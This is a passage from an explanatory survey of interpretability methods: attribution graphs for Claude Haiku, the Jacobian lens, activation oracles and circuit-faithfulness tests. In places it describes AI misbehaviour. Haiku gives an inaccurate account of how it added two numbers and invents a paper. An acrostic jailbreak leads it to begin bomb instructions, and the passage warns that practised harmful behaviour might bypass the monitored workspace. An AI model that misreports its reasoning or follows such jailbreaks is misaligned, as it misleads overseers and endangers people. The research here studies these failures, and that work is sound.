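Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ combines all the direct routes from $s$ to the target $t$, through the residual stream and the attention heads. The total input to the target, $h_t$, determines whether it becomes active. If a Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a Texas feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the Texas feature's input. The attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between nodes, which can be prompt tokens, features, error nodes or possible outputs.

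Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the arrows and scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. If $N$ is the resulting table of direct influences, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

For example, suppose the output gets 70 percent of its input from a Texas feature and 30 percent from an error node. The Texas feature gets 80 percent of its own input from the word "Dallas" and 20 percent from another error node. The influence of "Dallas" on the output is then 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent, and the other 44 percent comes from error nodes. The researchers keep the nodes that together account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 arrows.

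A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group related features by hand. In one prompt, three features responded to different forms of the word "digital", but only its first letter, D, mattered, so the researchers put them in one group. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step, but no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed.

Finally, they test the graph on the original model by changing the activations of a group of features and checking whether later features and the output change as predicted. When attention patterns are held fixed, the direct effect of one group on the next is almost certain to appear, because the test uses the same weights as the graph. Effects on the model's answer and on groups two or more steps away are therefore better evidence. The researchers often had to push a group to a negative multiple of its normal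 activation before the answer changed. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It could have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, or it could work out that the state is Texas and then find its capital. The same question later served as a test for circuits made of neurons.

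In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The two paths meet at features that promote the answer "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed each group of features in turn, having chosen and labeled the groups before they saw the results. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model answer with something other than a capital.

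In a further test, the researchers made a graph for the same question about Oakland and found the corresponding features for California. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap is stronger evidence than suppression alone because it produced a particular answer that the researchers could predict. Suppression might change the answer just by disrupting the model. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but some needed stronger activations. None of these tests shows how much of the original answer came from the two-step route and how much from the shortcut.

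### Rhymes, sums and unknown names

Lindsey and colleagues also prompted Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also replaced the planned words with "green" at each token in turn, which changed the ending only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, activating features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70 percent of the time. Few lines would have ended that way by chance, so this is good evidence that the features can determine the ending. But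 the researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found two main routes through Haiku. One estimates the size of the answer, using features for sums near 92. The other computes the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Together they give 95. Suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 but kept the tens digit. Suppressing those for a second number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92. The tests therefore support the separation into two routes better than they support any exact account of the arithmetic.

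When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. The graph showed no sign of this. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in quite different texts, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 1959 to the journal's volume number gives the year, here 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

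The researchers could also check their labels for addition features by running every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found many mistakes in the labels they had based only on examples of text. For instance, they had labelled the feature for 6 plus 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues expect such mistakes to be worse for features with vaguer subjects, such as the many related to refusal.

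The researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, using the name as an example of an unknown person, and the model replied that it couldn't answer. According to the graphs, features for being unable to answer are active by default in conversations with a user. When a name is familiar, as with the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress them. Activating the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name a sport, apparently at random. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes made the model's answer uncertain.

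The same mechanism may explain some invented facts. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, perhaps because the model recognised his name, and suppressing them strongly enough made it decline to answer. Contrary to prediction, however, activating the features for unknown names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Most of the other interventions also needed activations far above usual levels, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

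### How close the approximation is

Without error nodes, the replacement for the 18-layer research model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. Agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher, because Ameisen and colleagues left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80 percent confident. They do not report the agreement rate for Haiku, but its transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for the research model.

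Error nodes make up for these differences, but nobody can interpret them. Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much of the influence on the output can be traced all the way back to the prompt, which was 56 percent in the example above. When the research model was given the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", it was 61 percent, and the other 39 percent started in error nodes. With ordinary transcoders, 63 percent started in error nodes. Completeness, a more lenient measure, is the share of the direct input to the important nodes that comes from something other than error nodes. It was 80 percent for the graph that scored 61 percent on the first measure.

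Pruning removes more. If pruned nodes count as errors, completeness usually falls by about 20 percent. For a prompt in which the model had to complete an acronym, the researchers compared several settings:

| Share of influence kept when pruning | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 87% |
| 90% | 137 | 83% |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 70% |
| 70% | 27 | 58% |

The simplified diagrams in the two papers contain even less than the pruned graphs because the researchers left out many features with obvious roles, such as those indicating that a prompt is about mathematics. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain.

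They did measure how well the graphs predict the effects of changing the original model. For 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly by size. In another test, they made the same change in the research model and in its local replacement. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. The differences grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. A graph is therefore more reliable about the next few layers than about a long chain of steps.

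Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The figure is a rough judgement about prompts they chose themselves, and the published examples come from the successful quarter. They say that even in these examples they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The examples are good evidence that Haiku sometimes reasons in two steps or plans a rhyme, but they can't show how often it does.

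### What the graphs leave out

Because the method takes attention patterns from the original model, it can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position, which is sometimes the main thing to explain. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with the word "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally". It leaves out the step that makes an induction circuit work, in which a head attends to "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt".

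The same problem occurred with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that Haiku answered "B" because a feature for text that follows "(b)" was active on the correct answer. It doesn't show how the model singled out that answer, because this depended on attention. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that respond to correct answers and showed by intervention that they matter, but could only guess at the rest of the mechanism. The Chinchilla study could explain more about attention because it examined the queries and keys directly.

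A graph also normally contains only active features, so it omits part of the explanation when a model's behavior depends on a feature staying inactive. In the question about Michael Jordan, for example, the features for being unable to answer stayed inactive. The researchers found them by comparing that prompt with the one about Batkin. To make such a comparison, researchers need some idea of which prompt to use, but one of the method's main attractions is that they can explore a model without a hypothesis.

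Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of a phrase and asked Haiku how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word and began to give instructions before it stopped. The graphs for its first words did not show why it hadn't refused. After comparing them with the graph for a direct request, the researchers suspected that the model had not yet connected the word with the request for instructions. They found that activating a feature for making a bomb as soon as the word appeared could make the model refuse immediately.

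The method can also fail on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues applied it to a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what had led the model to refuse.

Long answers are also a problem, because each graph explains only one output token. Anthropic says understanding a graph takes a few hours of human effort even when the prompt has only tens of words. Models now often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Explaining such an answer would require a graph for each important token and some way of connecting them. The same concept may also appear as different features in different graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature for saying that word was active on all of them.

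### Attention, other models and long reasoning

An attention head's score for a position is the product of a query and a key, and both depend on the features active at their positions. Researchers can therefore divide the score among pairs of features, for example a query feature for "looking for a name" and a key feature for "this is a name". Ameisen and colleagues had pointed out that the number of pairs makes this difficult. With 100 active features at each of two positions, each head has 10,000 pairs. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* published a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to attribution graphs.

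Other researchers can now trace circuits in open models. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced a software library that makes attribution graphs for models with existing transcoders and lets users test the graphs by changing features. Training a cross-layer transcoder still takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

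One result from Haiku has held up in other models. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku uses many of the same features to complete a sentence about opposites in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced its features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, it gave a synonym in the right language each time. In *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, Jin and Harrasse describe cross-layer transcoders for four small models trained on five languages, with English making up 20 to 90 percent of the text. They measured how evenly each feature's activation was spread over the languages. In all four models, and in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the features in the middle layers were the most multilingual. A four-layer model did not show this pattern. Lindsey and colleagues had seen a similar difference between the middle and outer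 layers of Haiku, so the finding doesn't seem specific to Anthropic's models or its transcoders.

To study long reasoning, researchers have mostly used units larger than features. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, treat each sentence as a step. In one of their methods, they let the model continue 100 times from a given point and compare the final answers with and without a particular sentence. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, draw graphs showing how parts of the model's output influence later parts. Earlier methods connected each output token straight to the prompt and so missed the steps in between. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* reduces the computation needed for this kind of tracing by handling whole stretches of text at once.

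These graphs connect pieces of text, not features, so they can show that an answer depended on a certain sentence but not what the model computed from it. They could still help researchers decide which few tokens of a long answer are worth several hours of work on an attribution graph.

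## Putting internal states into words

An attribution graph is readable only if its nodes have labels. The largest dictionaries have millions of features, too many to label by hand, so researchers use language models to write the labels. Researchers have also developed ways to read concepts directly from the activations, without a dictionary.

### Writing and scoring labels

In automated labelling, a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly, with each token's activation marked, and writes a short label such as "names of American states". A second model then uses the label to make predictions about new passages, and the label's score depends on the accuracy of those predictions.

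In a detection test, the second model predicts which passages in a mixture activate the feature. The 95 percent that Tigges and colleagues reported for their neuron descriptions was a detection score. In a simulation test, the second model predicts the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Simulation takes more computation but also checks whether the label predicts how strongly the feature responds.

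A high score on either test can hide large errors. Suppose that a feature is active in one passage in 10,000, and that the second model correctly judges 95 percent of active passages and 95 percent of inactive ones. In a million ordinary passages, it would find 95 of the 100 active ones but also wrongly mark about 50,000 inactive ones as active. The label is far too broad, yet it would score 95 percent on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages.

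Simulation has a different weakness, in that a label can score well without covering all the words a feature responds to. If a feature's activations on five words are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the second model predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 from the label, the correlation is 0.97 even though the label doesn't cover one of the two words that activate the feature.

### The dataset illusion

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that labels also depend on where the example texts come from. They gave BERT about 625,000 sentences from Quora questions, two selections from Wikipedia, and novels, and looked at which sentences most activated each "neuron". Here "neuron" means one of the 768 numbers in BERT's final output for a sentence, not a unit inside an MLP.

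On the Quora questions, neuron 221 was most active for questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia selections, its top sentences began with a date and described historical events. In the novels, its top sentences described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a clear, consistent label and had no reason to doubt it.

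To find out how common this was, two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons and in 14 percent of the random sets. But they also found one in 82 percent of the sets for arbitrary directions in the activations. Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

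Bolukbasi and colleagues explain most of this by the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences are close together, so the ten farthest along any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the farthest sentences in one collection have little to do with those in another. Some directions had a stable meaning, but many had one only within a single collection. In any one collection, 23 to 30 percent of the neuron-word pairs tested showed the word becoming steadily more or less frequent along the neuron's direction. Only about 7 percent showed this in both the novels and the question-answering passages from Wikipedia.

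One remedy is to use more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took its examples from the Pile, a mixture of many smaller datasets, and checked that the top passages came from at least two of them. This makes a consistent pattern more convincing. But if a neuron activates most strongly on one kind of text, that text can still fill the list of examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided this by comparing the top passages from each dataset separately.

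### What a feature responds to and what it does

A label based on activating texts can miss what a feature adds to the model's computation, as it did for the neuron that adds "John". Such a label can score well on detection and simulation even if an auditor can't use it to predict what switching the feature off would change.

A quick way to label a feature's output is to multiply its decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which shows the tokens that the feature directly promotes. This applies the logit lens, which treats an intermediate state as if it were the final one. The method works poorly for features that act mainly through later layers. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes both the inputs that activate a feature and the outputs it promotes, including indirect effects through later parts of the model.

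### Agents that explain circuits

A harder task is to explain what each part of a circuit does and how the parts work together. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, AgenticInterpBench. It has 84 small transformers with 163 labelled parts. The right answers are known because each transformer was compiled from a short program, then trained further to give it more natural weights while keeping the role of each part. One of the transformers calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. An MLP marks every x, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks.

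The agent receives the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. For each part, it examines the activations, proposes a role, and tests the proposal by writing and running code that intervenes on the model. If the test fails, it proposes another role. Finally, it assigns each part to one of five categories and describes the part's role and the whole circuit's task.

| Model behind the agent | Right category | Description score (0 to 1) | Right task | Code ran without error |
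|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The category scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that always chose the most common category would be right 44 percent of the time. An agent might also guess some of the tasks from the examples alone. The description score is therefore the most informative. Two language models graded each description as wrong, partly right or right, and the researchers kept the lower grade. Even the best agents got little more than half the available marks.

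The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. More of their failures came from incomplete tests, code that didn't run, and hypotheses they never resolved. Anyone who relies on such an agent therefore risks accepting a description that was poorly tested. The circuits were also easy in some ways, since they averaged two parts each and the agents didn't have to find them first.

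Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on a ten-part circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight parts correctly, and GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly. Other researchers had already published an account of this circuit, so the agents may have remembered some of it. On the other hand, models newer than these, which date from early 2026, may do better.

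### The Jacobian lens

Researchers can translate a whole activation into words instead of labelling features one by one. The logit lens does this by applying the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. But models represent concepts differently in different layers, so the result is often meaningless in earlier layers.

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ changes the final residual stream at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these effects, giving the rate at which each number in the final stream changes with each number at layer $\ell$. The researchers average it over pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts:

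$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] \quad (t' \ge t), \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The lens replaces all the later layers with one fixed matrix, $J_\ell$, and returns a ranked list of tokens. A Jacobian computed on a single prompt would also reflect how that prompt uses a concept. Averaging over prompts removes this effect and leaves the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

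Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". In the middle layers the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

### The workspace and its causal tests

The researchers compare what the lens finds to the "global workspace" proposed in neuroscience, a shared space in the brain that many processes can read. In that theory, information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters this space. The researchers claim that a small part of each activation holds concepts that the model can report and reason with, while most processing takes place outside it. This is a claim about function, and they take no position on whether language models have subjective experience.

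Each token has its own lens direction in each layer. Typically about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once, and together they account for less than 10 percent of the variation in the activations. To test their role, the researchers swap two concepts. If $V$ contains the directions for "spider" and "ant", and $V^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, they calculate

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

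where $\sigma$ exchanges the two numbers in $c$. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" ends up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything else stays the same. After this swap, the model answered "6".

On 50 questions of this type, swapping the unspoken middle step produced the matching new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in Haiku 4.5. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model named. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

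These results leave open whether other directions for the same concept might work as well as the lens directions. To test this, the researchers derived a direction for each middle step without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied that step. They split each direction into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 percent of trials, and in only 6 percent when the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the lens directions in later layers.

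Some tasks don't depend on the workspace. With a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named and the author it chose as an example of that language, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish and noticed a French sentence in the middle of it. Removing the ten most active lens directions at every token, over a wide range of layers, barely affected sentiment classification but reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. An auditor therefore can't treat a concept's absence from the lens as evidence that the model isn't using it. The researchers warn that a sufficiently practised harmful behaviour might bypass the workspace.

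Anthropic asked Neel Nanda for a public assessment, *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. Nanda considers the evidence for some kind of working memory strong, and he and two colleagues reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. He also considered a rival explanation, that France and Paris share a general "Frenchness", so swapping the country swaps part of the answer. Anthropic's results count against this, because swapping the middle step took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model than swapping the answer. But on some of the Qwen prompts, the two swaps worked about equally well.

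Nanda is less confident in the lens as a measuring instrument. It can name only single-token concepts, and he expects it to miss some concepts and report others that aren't there. He recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. A commenter on the review tested whether the lens could detect that a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a classifier that only counts words scored 0.690, a smaller gap than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

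### Noise in the lens

In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens mostly returns meaningless tokens. Either those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens fails there. *R-lens* supports the second explanation, at least partly. It proposes that errors may build up as the Jacobian is calculated backward through the layers, and it reduces them by treating some of the nonlinear factors as constants. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the corrected lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, while the original didn't until layer 14. The correction made no improvement in the smallest models tested and the most in the largest.

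This weakens the claim that the workspace begins a third of the way through the model, but the lens isn't the only evidence for it. When Anthropic's researchers gave the model a blend of two country names, its activations reflected the proportions of the blend in early layers, then switched sharply to one country or the other at about that depth.

The averaging also introduces noise, because some token positions have erratic Jacobians and the original lens gives them the same weight as the rest. In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, which sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster. It then combines these Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor results. It also includes the R-lens correction and a filter for meaningless tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer, and in Anthropic's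 tests it revealed the middle steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. However, the lens still returns only a list of words and doesn't show how the concepts relate to one another.

The lens may also work less well on some models. The LessWrong post *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2, where the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested. The post fitted the lens on 30 text sequences and then on 150, compared with Anthropic's 1,000. The smaller sample probably doesn't explain the failure, because Anthropic found that ten prompts were almost enough. GPT-2's small size may partly explain it.

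### Models that answer questions about activations

An activation oracle can give whole sentences instead of a list of tokens. It is a language model that has learned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of the model they want to study. They write a prompt containing a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" After the second layer, they add the activation $v$ to the residual stream $h$ at its placeholder:

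$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

This gives the added vector the same length as $h$, so the oracle receives the direction of the activation but not its original size.

The training data contain about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answers questions about the instructions given to an assistant, such as what tone it should take. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, for instance whether a statement is true. In the third, it predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the ones that produced the activations. The third kind needs no human labels, so it can use any text. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took ten hours on one H100 chip.

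Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on facts they had planted in models by fine-tuning. They invented 100 people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food, and fine-tuned copies of four models on these facts. They then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Its answers were right about 14 percent of the time for the three open models and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5. The figure for an untrained copy of an open model was about 5 percent. The fine-tuned models themselves answered correctly more than 80 percent of the time when asked directly, so the oracles failed to recover most of the facts the models could produce. But the same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, so the facts may not have been clearly present in the activations.

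In another test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle found the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. It was right about secret instructions encoded in the prompt 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method.

### Plausible answers from elsewhere

An oracle can answer correctly without finding the answer in the activations. If the activations reveal that the text mentioned Marie Curie, an oracle asked about her field can answer "physics" from its own knowledge, whether or not the other model represented her field. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, showed that this could account for much of the apparent success of earlier methods. They asked questions such as which currency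 a country uses. An activation reader built on Llama 3.1 8B was right 64 percent of the time, and so was the ordinary model given only the original text and the question. With a model from Mistral, the reader scored 61 percent and the ordinary model 68 percent.

Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. On most of the tasks, answering from the reconstruction worked about as well as reading the activations directly. When the model reading the activations had knowledge that the model under study lacked, it often made up answers from that knowledge. The tests with planted facts are more informative because neither the prompt nor the oracle's training contained the answers, so accuracy above chance must come from the activations.

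Oracles also guess. Karvonen and colleagues did not train theirs to express uncertainty, and it often answered even when it had little evidence. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to training data in which many questions concern details of a prompt that the activations may not contain, which rewards guessing. They split a model's written reasoning in two and wrote new questions about the second part, which the oracle had to answer using only activations from the first. With this and other changes, the oracle's score for avoiding invented details rose from 69 to 85 percent, and its answers became more specific.

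They also found a simple way to filter out guesses. They asked the same question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight responses agreed. On the secret-word task, using activations from a single token, this raised accuracy from 47 to 94 percent, but it kept answers for only 19 percent of the cases and discarded about three fifths of the correct answers. The filter also can't catch errors that the oracle makes every time, such as those that come from its own beliefs about the subject.

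Bauer and colleagues have higher hopes for natural language autoencoders, which learn to describe an activation in words and then rebuild it from the description. The rebuilding step provides a training standard that doesn't depend on someone else's questions and answers. But a description could contain enough information to rebuild most of an activation and still include a false statement.

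## Testing an explanation by intervening on the model

The usual way to test a proposed circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see whether the model can still do the task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) set out three criteria for such tests and applied them to a circuit in GPT-2 small. That circuit became the most studied in any language model, and later work on it shows how much a circuit's score can depend on the details of the test.

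### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small must predict the next word of a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues scored the model by the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. Across 100,000 sentences built from templates, the difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

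A person could solve the task by listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. To find out how the model does it, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They copied a head's activation from a sentence with three unrelated names, but let the change travel only along chosen paths, so that they could see which later parts it affected directly. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads:

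| Class of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
| Induction | 4 | Use that record at the second "John" to signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Send the same signal by attending directly to the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Bring the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
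| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly copy a name, but matter mainly when the name movers are ablated |

The 26-head circuit leaves out the MLPs, which kept running in every main test. Ablating all of them except the first made the model assign a higher probability to the wrong name than to the right one, so the heads can't do the task without them.

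### Three criteria

Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference with everything else ablated. $C\setminus K$ is the circuit without a set of heads $K$. The criteria are:

- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** $|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ inside the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every head $v$ in the circuit, there is a set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)|$ is large.

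The circuit's logit difference fell short of the model's by 0.46, so it was 3.10. Dividing by 3.56 gives 87 percent.

That percentage treats a logit difference of zero as complete failure. Many later papers instead subtract the score of the empty circuit, in which every part is ablated:

$$f = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

If full ablation still left a difference of 1 in favor of the right name, the same circuit would score (3.10 − 1)/(3.56 − 1), or 82 percent. If the replacement activations came from sentences with the two names' roles swapped, full ablation would produce a difference of 3.56 in favor of the wrong name, and a circuit with a difference of 3.10 in favor of the right name would score (3.10 + 3.56)/(3.56 + 3.56), or 94 percent. Zero is a reasonable baseline for Wang and colleagues' own test because their ablation removes the information about which name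 is which.

Completeness matters because a model may do the same thing in two places. A circuit containing only one of two identical mechanisms is still faithful. But if that mechanism is the set of components $K$ removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit stops working while the full model performs as before. Wang and colleagues couldn't try every $K$, so they removed random sets of heads and whole classes of heads, and the circuit and model still performed similarly. A search for the worst case did find sets whose removal produced a gap between them of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain them.

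"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a naive circuit with only 13 of the 26 heads in its full circuit. The naive circuit came within 0.1 of the whole model's average logit difference, a better faithfulness score than the 26-head circuit's. But removing random sets of heads, or whole classes of them, easily showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, so a better faithfulness score doesn't guarantee a better explanation.

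The minimality test checks whether a circuit includes heads it doesn't need. Removing all four S-inhibition heads left the circuit with a logit difference of 0.24, and restoring one raised it to 1.01. Every head passed, but the weakest backup heads passed only narrowly, changing the difference by 0.04, about 1 percent of the full model's logit difference.

### What to put in place of a removed part

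Setting a component's activation to zero removes all the information it carries. But zero is an arbitrary value that the activation may never take in normal operation, and later layers may depend on the component's usual output. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing activations gave noisy results.

They instead used average activations, taken over sentences from the same template with three different names. Averaging removes information that varies between the sentences, such as which name occurs twice, and keeps what they share, such as that a name comes next. The average may still be an activation that no real sentence produces. Resampling avoids this by copying the activation from one other prompt, which is the same operation as activation patching. However, it also brings in information specific to that prompt.

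Gao and colleagues, who also used averages, argue that unrealistic activations should harm a circuit's performance much more often than they help it, so the scores are unlikely to be too high. They also found that using averages produced much more complete circuits than activation patching did.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, argue that replacing activations with zeros and replacing them with averages test different tasks. Zeros are appropriate if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and averages if it should only explain how the model computes which name to output.

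Zeroing a connection and resampling it can lead to different conclusions about whether it belongs to a circuit. One example is a tiny transformer compiled to calculate what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Zeroing the connection destroys that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Resampling replaces the positions with identical ones from another prompt, so nothing changes and the connection is left out. Three automatic search methods based on resampling had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit because they were scored against a circuit defined by zeroing. When scored against one defined by resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

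Researchers must choose between removing whole parts of a model and removing the connections between them. Removing a head changes the input of everything that reads from it, while cutting one connection affects only one receiver, which is more precise but usually takes more work and computation. Miller and colleagues recommend matching the test to the circuit's description. The indirect-object circuit consists of connections, but Wang and colleagues tested it by removing heads.

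### How much the choices matter

When Miller and colleagues cut connections instead, the scores rose substantially. The version of the test that best matched the original hypothesis restricted the ablations to the token positions that the circuit specifies. Its median score was well over 100 percent, so the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower with resampling than with averages, and lower when the circuit didn't distinguish between token positions. They were higher when more sentences were used to calculate the averages.

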